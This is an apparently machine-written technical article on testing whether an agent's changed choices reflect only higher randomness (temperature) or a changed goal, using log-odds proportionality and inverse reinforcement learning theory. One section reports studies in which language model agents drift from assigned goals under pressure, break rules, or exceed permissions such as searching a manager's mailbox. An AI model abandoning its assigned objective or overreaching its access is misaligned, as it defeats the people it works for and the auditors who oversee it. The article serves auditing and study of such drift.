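# Testing whether a change in an agent's choices is only a change of temperature

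## Why are extra randomness and a changed goal hard to tell apart?

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a shopper, a trading program, or a language model that operates software tools. Few agents choose the same way every time they face the same options, so researchers who model choice usually describe an agent by what it wants and how randomly it acts on those wants. They call the amount of randomness the agent's *temperature*. When an agent starts to choose differently, its temperature, its wants, or both may have changed. The question is whether a record of its choices before and after the change can show that only the temperature changed.

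### One commuter, three ways to work

Each morning, a commuter chooses between three *actions*: cycling, taking the bus or calling a taxi. The *state* is the situation in which the commuter chooses, such as a dry or a rainy morning. *Reward* is a number for how good each step is when it happens, here the comfort of the trip minus its cost. An *action value* is what the commuter expects to gain by taking an action in a state and then continuing. Cycling to work also means having a bicycle at the office in the evening, so the action value of cycling includes the ride home. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the standard formal version, in which an action value is the expected sum of rewards from that action onward, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones.

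Suppose that on a dry morning the action values are 3 for cycling, 2 for the bus and 0 for a taxi. The usual rule for turning such values into probabilities is the *softmax*. It divides each value by the temperature $T$, raises the number $e$ to the result, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/T)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/T)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$. At a temperature of 1, the commuter cycles on 70.5% of dry mornings, takes the bus on 26.0% and takes a taxi on 3.5%. Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, explain that the agent always takes the best option as the temperature falls towards zero, and that all options become equally likely as it rises without limit. Between these extremes, a higher temperature makes the shares more even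 but never changes their order, so the commuter still cycles more often than they take the bus or a taxi.

The rule looks simpler in terms of *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of one action divided by that of another in the same state. The sum in the denominator cancels, and what remains is

$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{T}$$

The log-odds of cycling over the bus are 1, and those of the bus over a taxi are 2. The log-odds of cycling over a taxi are the sum of these, 3, so they add no information. A state with three actions therefore has two independent log-odds, or *contrasts*, and a state with $A$ actions has $A-1$.

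### What one set of choices leaves open

The rule depends only on the ratio of value to temperature. A second commuter might care twice as much about everything, with values of 6, 4 and 0, and also be twice as random, with a temperature of 2. Like the first, this commuter cycles on 70.5% of dry mornings, takes the bus on 26.0% and takes a taxi on 3.5%. An observer therefore can't tell which of the two has stronger preferences and more randomness. Watching for longer only gives a more precise estimate of the ratio. Adding rainy mornings doesn't help either, because doubling both the values and the temperature leaves the choices on those mornings unchanged too.

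The same is true of agents that plan many steps ahead. Skalse and colleagues define a *Boltzmann-rational* agent as one that applies the softmax to the action values of the best possible plan. Multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the best plan unchanged and multiplies all its action values by that number. Multiplying the temperature by the same number then restores the original choice probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the temperature is known, such an agent's choices determine its reward, except for changes to the reward that preserve the differences between action values within each state. If the temperature is unknown, the choices don't determine the scale of the reward either.

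Reverdy and Leonard can estimate temperature from choices because they take the value of each option as known. That may be reasonable in a laboratory where the experimenter sets the payoffs, but an auditor of a language model doesn't have those values.

### Why two sets of choices can say more

A month later the commuter is cycling less. The table gives the dry-morning choices before, and then for two possible explanations.

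| | Cycle | Bus | Taxi | Log-odds, cycle over bus | Log-odds, bus over taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 1 | 2 |
| After, if the temperature doubled | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 0.5 | 1 |
| After, if cycling is worth 0.5 less | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 0.5 | 2 |

An observer who counts only bicycle and bus trips can't tell the two explanations apart, because the log-odds of cycling over taking the bus fall from 1 to 0.5 under both. Counting taxi trips as well distinguishes them, because a commuter who has become careless takes taxis more than three times as often as before, while one who now likes cycling less takes them only slightly more often.

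This works because the comparison needs only the ratio of the new temperature to the old, which is a single unknown number, even though neither temperature can be known from choices alone. The choices supply one equation for every contrast, so dry and rainy mornings together supply four, and ten states with three actions each would supply twenty. One equation is enough to fix the ratio, and the others can be used to check it, since a change in temperature alone must multiply all log-odds by the same factor. However, no amount of data can distinguish a doubled temperature from a commuter who has come to care exactly half as much about everything, because both produce the same choices.

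### Why an auditor needs to know

Extra randomness and a changed goal call for different responses. If the agent has only become more random, an auditor can lower its *decoding temperature*, the number that divides a language model's next-token scores when it generates text, or run the agent several times and keep its most common answer. Neither works if the agent has a new objective, because it will pursue that objective in every run, and more reliably at a lower temperature. The auditor then has to look for the cause in the agent's training or in the text it has been reading, and may have to take the agent out of service in the meantime.

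Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a closely related difference. They split a model's errors into bias, meaning consistent error in one direction, and variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. When they averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. (They also point out that averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, where nobody can reset the situation and try again.)

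Splitting error into bias and variance does not test whether only the temperature changed, because bias is the distance between average behaviour and a target, and a change in temperature moves the average. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each unit test of the agent's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the agent passes a given test with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so variance is a fraction $p$ of the total error. If extra randomness lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6, both terms grow, but variance's share of the error falls from 90% to 60%. The agent's errors then look *more* consistent by this measure, even though the agent has become noisier.

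### What the goal-drift experiments measured

Researchers have studied such changes in language model agents as *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned objective. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that manages a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pressure it to pursue a rival goal such as profit. The main drift score is how far the share of the budget spent on stocks that suit the assigned goal falls below the share in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

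A score of 0.2 could come from an agent that has begun to care about profit or from one that has begun to pick stocks carelessly. The scoring also counts random variation as drift, because Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero in each pair of runs before they average. If half the runs land 0.1 above the baseline and half land 0.1 below it, the average score is 0.05, although average behaviour has not changed. Even an agent with no objective could get the maximum score. In a follow-up experiment, they filled the agent's history with random strings, and they note that an agent that just kept copying these would be unable to use its tools and would get that score.

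Higher temperature alone cannot explain very high scores, because it pushes an agent towards equal shares and not past them. With profit as the assigned goal and a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, meaning they put less than a tenth of the budget into the assigned kind of stock. These agents had either reversed their preference or stopped buying. When asked for its goal after the hardest runs of another experiment, GPT-4o mini named one that conflicted with its assignment in a large majority of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers look more like a changed objective than noise, but they are self-reports, which Arike and colleagues treat as possibly unfaithful.

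*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading experiment with newer models. Its score runs from 0, with all the money behind the assigned goal, to 1, with all of it behind the rival goal, so choosing at random gives 0.5. A score that stays well above 0.5 therefore points to more than randomness, while a score of 0.3 could come from either extra randomness or a changed goal. Most of the newer models stayed close to 0 under pressure, but several of these drifted when they continued from the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. In one variant, the researchers reversed the assigned goal partway through. The models then nearly always followed one goal or the other completely, and some stayed with the old one, which is hard to explain as randomness. The researchers kept the decoding temperature at its default of 1.0, but that alone doesn't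 rule out extra randomness, because a long history can flatten the model's next-token scores before the temperature is applied.

A yes-or-no score has the same limitation. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another and checked at each of twelve steps whether the agent broke it. When GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency ahead of security and comments in the code argued for security, it was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth step. Extra randomness between two options would have raised the rate only to about half. Lower rates are harder to interpret, and Saebo and colleagues suspect that some violations without any pressure were failures of capability. They also found that agents abandoned rules against security and privacy more readily than rules in favour of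 them. This is good evidence of what the models prefer but weaker evidence that the preference changed during the run, because the same rise in temperature affects two rules unequally if the preferences were unequal from the start. If the log-odds of obeying two rules are 4 and 1, doubling the temperature raises violations of the first from 2% to 12% and of the second from 27% to 38%.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used much richer data, comparing a model's full next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, at each turn of a conversation. They then reduced the comparison to a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. That number can hide whether randomness or the goal has changed. In the commuter example, doubling the temperature gives a divergence of 0.09 from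 the original dry-morning choices, and lowering the value of cycling from 3 to 2.1 gives 0.10.

Repeated runs of an unchanged agent can help show whether a behaviour is a consistent tendency, but not whether that tendency is new. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that exceed their permissions, for example by searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email. These agents overreach in pursuit of the user's goal, not a new one. Across four runs of the tasks, each model's overall drift rate had a standard deviation below 0.02. That steadiness doesn't rule out randomness, because with several hundred tasks per run, tossing a coin for each task would give a rate about as steady. Stronger evidence of a tendency is that drift recurs on the same tasks. For the three models that drifted most, a task that showed drift at all showed it in about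 83–86% of runs, where a coin would give 53%. The overreach is therefore a firm tendency in particular situations.

An agent may also change its behaviour for good reasons. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) follows coding agents that build browser games over about a thousand model calls. On large tasks, gpt-6.1-sol kept to its goal throughout, but its adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run. Most of the off-plan work served the goal, typically because the scope had grown with approval. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no general criterion for goal drift in current practice, and describes distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation as an open challenge. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, objects that aggregate drift scores cannot identify which failure occurred.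 The paper separates agents that abandon a plan from agents that apply it to the wrong object, but has no category for randomness.

Each of these scores reduces many choices to one number, and when the change in temperature is unknown, a value can be chosen for it that accounts for that number. The underlying experiments contain more information. The trading agents, for instance, face a different selection of stocks each quarter, so they pass through many states. The scores leave out how likely the agent was to take each available action in each state, before and after the change.

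## What does a pure temperature change predict?

A *pure temperature change* alters how randomly an agent chooses while its action values stay as they were. Write $\ell(a,b \mid s)$ for the log-odds of action $a$ over action $b$ in state $s$ before the change and $\ell'(a,b \mid s)$ for the same log-odds afterwards, and let the temperature go from $T$ to $T'$. For a Boltzmann-rational agent,

$$\ell(a,b \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{T}, \qquad \ell'(a,b \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{T'}$$

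Both expressions have the same numerator, so the unknown action values drop out:

$$\ell'(a,b \mid s) = k\,\ell(a,b \mid s), \qquad k = \frac{T}{T'}$$

The *common factor* $k$ is the same for every pair of actions in every state. Doubling the temperature gives $k = 0.5$, and halving it gives $k = 2$. The derivation requires action values that do not themselves depend on the temperature. A Boltzmann-rational agent meets this condition because it values each action as if it would follow the best possible plan from then on, so its own later slips never enter the calculation. (An agent that allows for those slips can break the rule.)

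The same prediction holds for probabilities. Raising each old probability to the power $k$ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the new probabilities:

$$P'(a \mid s) = \frac{P(a \mid s)^k}{\sum_b P(b \mid s)^k}$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying a neural network's scores, the numbers it produces before the softmax, by $k$. *Sparse Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that this equivalence lets one change a model's temperature without access to its scores.

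### What stays fixed and what does not

A pure temperature change multiplies every log-odds by the same factor $k$, so the ratio of any two log-odds stays the same. If a commuter's preference for cycling over the bus is half as strong, in log-odds, as their preference for the bus over a taxi, it stays half as strong at any temperature. The ratio also stays the same when one preference is measured on dry mornings and the other on rainy ones.

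Multiplying by a positive number also keeps the sign of every log-odds, so the order of the actions stays the same. An agent that was indifferent between two actions stays indifferent, because zero times $k$ is zero. We can test this last prediction without estimating $k$. If an agent used to choose equally often between two actions and now chooses one of them 60% of the time, a
change of temperature can't explain the shift. Stronger preferences change more in absolute terms. With $k = 0.5$, a log-odds of 4 falls by 2, while one of 0.2 falls by 0.1.

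The points on a plot of new log-odds against old, one for each contrast, therefore all lie on a straight line through the origin with slope $k$. Mattei and Loureiro trace this one-parameter model back to Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probability forecasts of yes-or-no events were well calibrated.

An action's share of choices can rise and then fall as the temperature increases. It rises while the action's value is below the average value of the agent's choices at that temperature, and falls while it is above. The commuter in the previous section, whose options have values of 3, 2 (the bus) and 0, takes the bus on about 26% of dry mornings at a temperature of 1. That share rises to 34.6% at a temperature of about 4.3, then falls towards a third.

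Pooling choices from different states can make a rise in temperature look like a fall. Mattei and Loureiro warn that a higher temperature makes shares more even for each input separately, but not necessarily overall. Suppose a commuter chooses only between cycling and the bus, with log-odds for cycling of 6 on dry mornings and −2 on rainy ones, and half of all mornings are rainy. This commuter cycles on 55.8% of mornings. If the temperature doubles, the log-odds halve to 3 and −1, and the overall share of cycling rises to 61.1%. The log-odds calculated from the pooled shares rise from 0.23 to 0.45, which looks like *less* randomness. An auditor therefore has to calculate log-odds separately for each state.

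### Why a measure of randomness is not enough

Measuring how random the agent has become is not a sufficient test, because other changes can affect randomness as well as temperature. The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. For three actions, entropy runs from 0 nats, when the agent always does the same thing, to 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. The table shows an agent whose log-odds of A and B against C start at 2 and 1, and two ways it might change.

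| | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Log-odds, A over C | Log-odds, B over C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| After, if the temperature doubled | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| After, if only A lost value | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |

Entropy rises from 0.83 to about 1.02 nats in both cases. The small difference, 1.020 against 1.017, comes from using round numbers. If the log-odds of A fell by 1.05 instead of 1, the two entropies would agree to three decimal places.

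Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature always raises entropy within a state, unless the agent is indifferent between all the actions there. A fall in entropy within a state therefore rules out a rise in temperature, but entropy can also rise for other reasons. Other measures of spread have the same weakness. Suppose the agent came to like C best and A least, and now chose A, B and C with probabilities 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506. These are the probabilities in the doubled-temperature row in reverse order, so any measure that ignores which action is which gives the same result for this change in preferences as for a doubling of the temperature.

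The ratio of the log-odds of A over C to the log-odds of B over C distinguishes a temperature change from a reward change. It is 2 before either change, 2 after the temperature doubles and 1 after A loses value. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, show that such ratios measure what an agent values. If the agent has no built-in leaning towards any option, and the value of C is set at 0 and that of B at 1, the ratio equals the value of A.

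Mattei and Loureiro show that, of all the distributions with a given entropy, the one that a temperature change produces has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, provided that one action is the clear favourite and none has zero probability. In the example, doubling the temperature gives a divergence of 0.07 from the old choices, while the reward change that reaches the same entropy gives 0.14. However, the result concerns one state at a time, so an agent could satisfy it even if its temperature were multiplied by a different factor in each state, whereas a pure temperature change requires the same factor in all of them.

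### The converse

So far the argument runs from a temperature change to proportional log-odds. An auditor needs to reason in the other direction. Suppose that a single positive $k$ satisfies $\ell' = k\ell$ for every pair of actions in every state. Pick any action $r$ in state $s$ as a reference, and set $T' = T/k$. Then

$$\frac{P'(a \mid s)}{P'(r \mid s)} = \exp\big(k\,\ell(a,r \mid s)\big) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,r)}{T'}\right)$$

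Now add this up over all actions $a$. The new probabilities sum to one, so the left-hand side becomes $1/P'(r \mid s)$, which fixes the probability of the reference action. Putting that back into the equation gives

$$P'(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/T')}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/T')}$$

The new behaviour is therefore exactly the softmax of the *old* action values at the new temperature. The auditor doesn't need to know $T$, because any positive $T$ has a matching $T'$.

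The test needs two records of behaviour, because a single record can never contradict the Boltzmann-rational model if the agent takes every action with some positive probability. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that such an agent's choices are the softmax of some set of action values, and that any set of action values corresponds to some reward. Comparing two records can show that more than the temperature differs between them.

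### Would a weaker check do?

Checking that the agent's favourite action never changes would be easier than measuring log-odds. A 2026 result seems at first to justify this shortcut. Mattei and Loureiro studied calibration, in which engineers adjust a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right. They considered all linear adjustments, in which each new score is a weighted sum of the old scores plus a constant:

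$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

With three actions, the weights $\mathbf{W}$ and constants $\mathbf{b}$ contain twelve free numbers. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the adjustment never changes which actions score highest, whatever the original scores, then it must have the form

$$\mathbf{W} = \beta\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{1}\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{T}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \gamma\mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

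The term $\beta\mathbf{I}$ multiplies every score by $\beta$. The other terms add the same amount to every score, so the softmax cancels them. $\beta$ is the only one of the twelve numbers that still affects the choices, and it has the same role as $k$. Temperature scaling is thus the only linear adjustment that always preserves the top choice.

The proof uses tied scores. If all scores are zero, every action ties for first place, and the actions stay tied only if all the constants in $\mathbf{b}$ are equal. Ties between two or three actions then show that the weights must have the required pattern. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different method. For each class, it takes the region of score vectors where that class has the highest score, then finds the matrices that map every such region into itself.

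The theorem doesn't justify the shortcut, because it requires the top choice to stay the same for every possible set of scores, and an auditor sees only some of them. For example, subtracting 1 from A's score is a linear adjustment and not a change of temperature, but it leaves A on top wherever A was ahead by more than 1. An auditor who observed only such states would see no change in the top choice.

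A pure temperature change also has to adjust the scores linearly. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) points out that applying any one strictly increasing function to all the scores preserves the order of the actions, and that temperature scaling is the special case of multiplying by a positive constant. For instance, cubing scores of 2, 1 and 0 for actions A, B and C gives 8, 1 and 0. The order is the same, but the log-odds of A over C are now eight times those of B over C, whereas a temperature change would have kept them at twice.

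Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use a stricter condition. They model how people choose under different deadlines and require that if the preference for $a$ over $b$ is stronger than the preference for $c$ over $d$ at one deadline, it is also stronger at every other. Together with standard assumptions about choice, this implies that only the noise differs between deadlines. But their theorem assumes a continuous range of options, such as all possible sums of money. The condition is too weak for an agent with only a handful of actions, so the auditor has to check the ratios between preference strengths as well as their order. For example, when cycling became worth 0.5 less to the commuter in the previous section, the log-odds of cycling over the bus, the bus over a taxi and cycling over a taxi went from 1, 2 and 3 to 0.5, 2 and 2.5. The order stayed the same, but the ratio of the first two went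 from 1:2 to 1:4.

### Reward changes that look like a temperature change

Some reward changes multiply every log-odds by the same positive factor, so no test of proportionality can detect them. The simplest is the positive rescaling of all rewards described in the previous section. If every reward becomes $c$ times as large, the common factor becomes $k = cT/T'$.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to speed up training without altering the best behaviour. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

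$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. (With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts for 90% of an immediate one.) Along any path, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against what it pays on leaving, and only the starting term survives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

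Every action value in state $s$ therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the differences between action values don't change. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves a matching result for agents that are still learning. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same choices as one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimates for all actions in $s$. This holds for any choice rule that depends only on differences between action values, such as the softmax.

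Suppose, for example, that being at the office with a bicycle has a potential of 1, every other state has a potential of 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9 between morning and evening. The commuter then gets a bonus of 0.9 on arriving by bicycle and a penalty of 1 on leaving in the evening. Discounted to the morning, the penalty is 0.9, so it cancels the bonus and the morning choice doesn't change. In the evening, the penalty applies however the commuter goes home, so it doesn't affect that choice either.

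A third kind of change, which Skalse and Abate call *S′-redistribution*, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a taxi is quick on half of all mornings and stuck in traffic on the other half. Making the quick trips worth 1 more and the slow ones worth 1 less leaves the value of taking a taxi unchanged.

If every contrast of a Boltzmann-rational agent is known, only these three changes and their combinations go undetected. Skalse and Abate also prove that these are exactly the changes that preserve the agent's ranking of all policies, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing in every state. Any reward change that alters this ranking must therefore break proportionality somewhere, so the undetected changes are the ones that matter least in the environment where the auditor made the observations.

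That reassurance doesn't hold in a new environment. If a new road makes every taxi trip quick, taxis become worth 1 more to the commuter whose rewards shifted between outcomes, and the hidden change can start to affect choices. Shaping stops cancelling if the discount factor changes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the evening penalty counts for only 0.5 in the morning, against a bonus of 0.9, so cycling gains 0.4. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to a maximum of 1. They prove that rewards which produce identical behaviour in one environment can be at distance 1 in another, however small the difference in how actions lead to outcomes. The same holds for any difference in the discount factor, provided that actions have some influence on what happens next. These are worst-case results, and they don't show how often an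 actual reward change would have this effect.

Finally, a reward change can go undetected because it affects only contrasts that nobody has observed. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited records of an agent's behaviour give no information about rewards in situations that it can never reach. In practice, the larger gap in the auditor's knowledge is about situations that the agent can reach but the auditor hasn't watched. Reward changes there often affect choices elsewhere, because an action's value includes the rewards expected to follow it. A commuter who comes to dislike cycling home in the evening will also cycle less in the morning. But if the commuter comes to dislike taking a taxi home, which was never part of the best plan, no morning action value changes, and an observer who watches only the mornings will miss the reward change.

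### When the factor is zero or negative

If $k = 0$, every new log-odds is zero and the agent chooses uniformly at random in every state. Uniform choice is the limit as the temperature rises, though no finite temperature reaches it. An agent would also choose uniformly if it had stopped caring about anything or had been replaced by a random number generator. Any set of old preferences fits these choices equally well, and the ratios that would identify the preferences are zero divided by zero. Information about preferences is also lost as the temperature falls to zero, because the log-odds between unequal actions grow without limit and the agent's choices show only which action is best, not by how much.

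A negative $k$ also puts all the points on a straight line through the origin, but the line slopes downwards. Every preference has reversed, and their relative strengths are unchanged. In the three-action example, the agent that came to like C best has $k = -0.5$. Temperatures are positive, so no change of temperature can produce a negative $k$, and a close fit with one is strong evidence that the agent's action values have changed. An auditor who checks only how straight the line is would miss this, so the test must also require a positive slope.

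For one-off choices, flipping the sign of the reward gives $k = -1$ if the temperature stays the same. In longer tasks it usually doesn't, because the best plan for the flipped reward differs from the best plan for the original, so the new action values are not a mirror image of the old. The points would then usually be scattered off any single line, so a negative factor doesn't simply mean that the reward was flipped.

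## For which kinds of agent does the prediction hold?

The prediction that a change of temperature multiplies all log-odds by one common factor holds for Boltzmann-rational agents, whose choices are the softmax of action values that don't depend on the temperature. For many other agents, a plain *proportionality test*, which checks for such a factor, can make a change of temperature look like a change of reward, or the reverse. An auditor can often correct for this, but has to know what kind of agent made the choices.

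In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study observers who infer a reward from behaviour using a wrong model of the agent. If the observer correctly assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational and is wrong only about its temperature, the inferred reward is still guaranteed to rank all policies correctly. Any other error in the model removes this guarantee. They also note that human choices differ detectably from choices simulated with the standard models, so someone auditing people's choices can't expect any of these models to fit exactly.

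### Agents that plan for their own randomness

Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, a *soft-optimal planner* accounts for its own future randomness when it computes action values. Economists attribute this randomness to shocks that only the agent sees, such as passing moods, which randomly raise or lower the value of each action just before the agent chooses. Machine-learning researchers attribute it to a bonus the agent gets for the entropy of its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that both accounts predict the same choices if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) and match the bonus in size. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the shocks more plausible for people, since it isn't clear why anyone would value randomness for its own sake.

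Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the planner's action values as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = T \ln \sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/T)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. The second formula makes this the *soft Bellman equation*. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, $V(s)$ would simply be the value of the best action in $s$. For the planner it is larger, by up to $T \ln A$ in a state with $A$ actions. The temperature therefore appears inside the action values, and changing it changes them.

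Suppose that actions *a* and *c* both end the task, with *a* giving a reward of 1 and *c* a reward of 0. Action *b* gives a reward of 0 but leads to a second choice between two actions that each give a reward of 1. Rewards are not discounted. The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5.

| | Value of *b* | Log-odds, *a* over *c* | Log-odds, *b* over *c* | Log-odds, *b* over *a* |
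|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 1.69 | 1 | 1.69 | 0.69 |
| $T = 0.5$ | 1.35 | 2 | 2.69 | 0.69 |
| Factor | | 2 | 1.59 | 1 |

The reward is the same in both rows, but the three log-odds change by three different factors because *b* leads to a second choice between two options. When the planner reaches that choice, it will take whichever option the shocks make better at that moment, so it values *b* at more than 1. The extra value is $T \ln 2$, which shrinks as the shocks get smaller. The log-odds of *b* over *a* stay constant because there are three ways to earn 1, two of them through *b*, and the planner takes each equally often at any temperature, so it always chooses *b* twice as often as *a*.

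A temperature change can even reverse this agent's preferences. If the two later actions each gave a reward of 0.9, the planner would prefer *b* at temperatures above about 0.14 and *a* below that. A change in the most preferred action therefore rules out a pure temperature change for a Boltzmann-rational agent, but not for a soft-optimal planner.

Some agents expect their future choices to be random but gain nothing from the randomness, because it consists of slips. Their log-odds can depart from the common factor in the other direction. Suppose *b* leads to a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. An agent that allows for its slips expects an average reward of 0.73 after *b* at temperature 1, and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. Halving the temperature therefore raises its log-odds of *b* over *c* from 0.73 to 1.76, a factor of 2.41 instead of 2.

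The direct test is still valid for some contrasts. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, whatever follows adds equally to both values and cancels in their difference. Actions *a* and *c* both end the task, so the log-odds of *a* over *c* change by exactly 2.

### Testing rewards instead of log-odds

For all other contrasts, the auditor can infer rewards from the choices and test whether the rewards are proportional. This requires knowing the discount factor and how actions lead to states, and choosing a *normalisation*, a convention for picking one reward among the many that fit. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any assumed value function, exactly one reward produces both. The choices therefore leave the value $V(s)$ of each state undetermined.

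The classical way to fix these numbers is to choose an *anchor action* $a_s$ in each state and set its reward to zero. Choices reveal rewards only in units of the temperature, so write $u = r/T$ and $v = V/T$. Adapted to these units, the recovery that Kang sets out has two main equations. The auditor first solves

$$v(s) = -\ln P(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s, a_s]$$

for all states together, which is a set of linear equations, and then computes

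$$u(s,a) = \ln P(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s, a]$$

The auditor recovers the rewards once from the old choices and once from the new ones. If only the temperature changed, the new value of every reward is the old value multiplied by the same factor, $k = T/T'$.

In the example, we can use *c* as the anchor for the first choice and either later action as the anchor for the second. The planner picks each of the two later actions half the time, so $v$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, in the state where it makes the second choice. Subtracting this from the log-odds of *b* over *c* gives a recovered reward for *b* of 1 before the change and 2 after it. The recovered reward for *a* also goes from 1 to 2, and those of the later actions stay at 0, so a single factor of 2 relates all the recovered rewards before and after the change.

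The recovered reward for *b* is 1, although *b* really pays nothing. The anchor set the later payment to zero, so the recovery moved that payment forward to *b*, which is an instance of potential shaping. Rawat and Rust warn that assuming a known reward for one action in each state is "far from innocuous", because a false assumption leads to wrong rewards and can lead to wrong predictions about new environments. The proportionality test avoids this problem because the same payment moves forward at both temperatures, but it needs the anchor to be zero. If the auditor set the reward of *c* to 1 in both records, the recovered rewards for *a* would be 2 and 3, a factor of 1.5.

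Estimates are unreliable when the agent seldom takes the anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) therefore allows other normalisations, such as setting the average reward over all actions in each state to zero, and finds its method more stable than an anchor-based one when anchor actions are rare. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs no anchor and picks a reward by least squares, with weights that come from the agent's long-run behaviour. Because those weights change when the agent changes, a pure temperature change gives a single factor only if the auditor uses the same weights for both records.

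Moving from log-odds to rewards loses no equations, because there are as many normalised rewards as contrasts. The same reward changes also remain undetectable from choices. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes are the only reward changes that leave a soft-optimal planner's choices unchanged, as they are for a Boltzmann-rational agent. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on shaping to tasks that end after a fixed number of steps.

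The main drawback is that the auditor has to get more assumptions right. If the auditor wrongly assumed a discount factor of 0.5 in the example, the recovered reward for *b* would change by a factor of 1.74 while that for *a* changed by 2, and an agent whose goal had not changed would seem to have a new one. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that nearly all models of behaviour are sensitive to errors in the discount factor or in how actions lead to states. However, they require the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward, and they expect small errors in these assumptions to matter less.

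The repair also causes errors when applied to the wrong agent. A Boltzmann-rational agent in the same task would value *a* and *b* equally, and both of their log-odds over *c* would double from 1 to 2. The reward calculation would still subtract 0.69 from the log-odds of *b*, giving a factor of 4.26 instead of 2. Both models can fit a single record of behaviour equally well, so the auditor can't tell from it which kind of agent produced it. An auditor who controls the agent's temperature can change it deliberately and see which version of the test gives a single factor. Otherwise, it is sensible to run both versions. If they disagree, the conclusion depends on how the agent plans.

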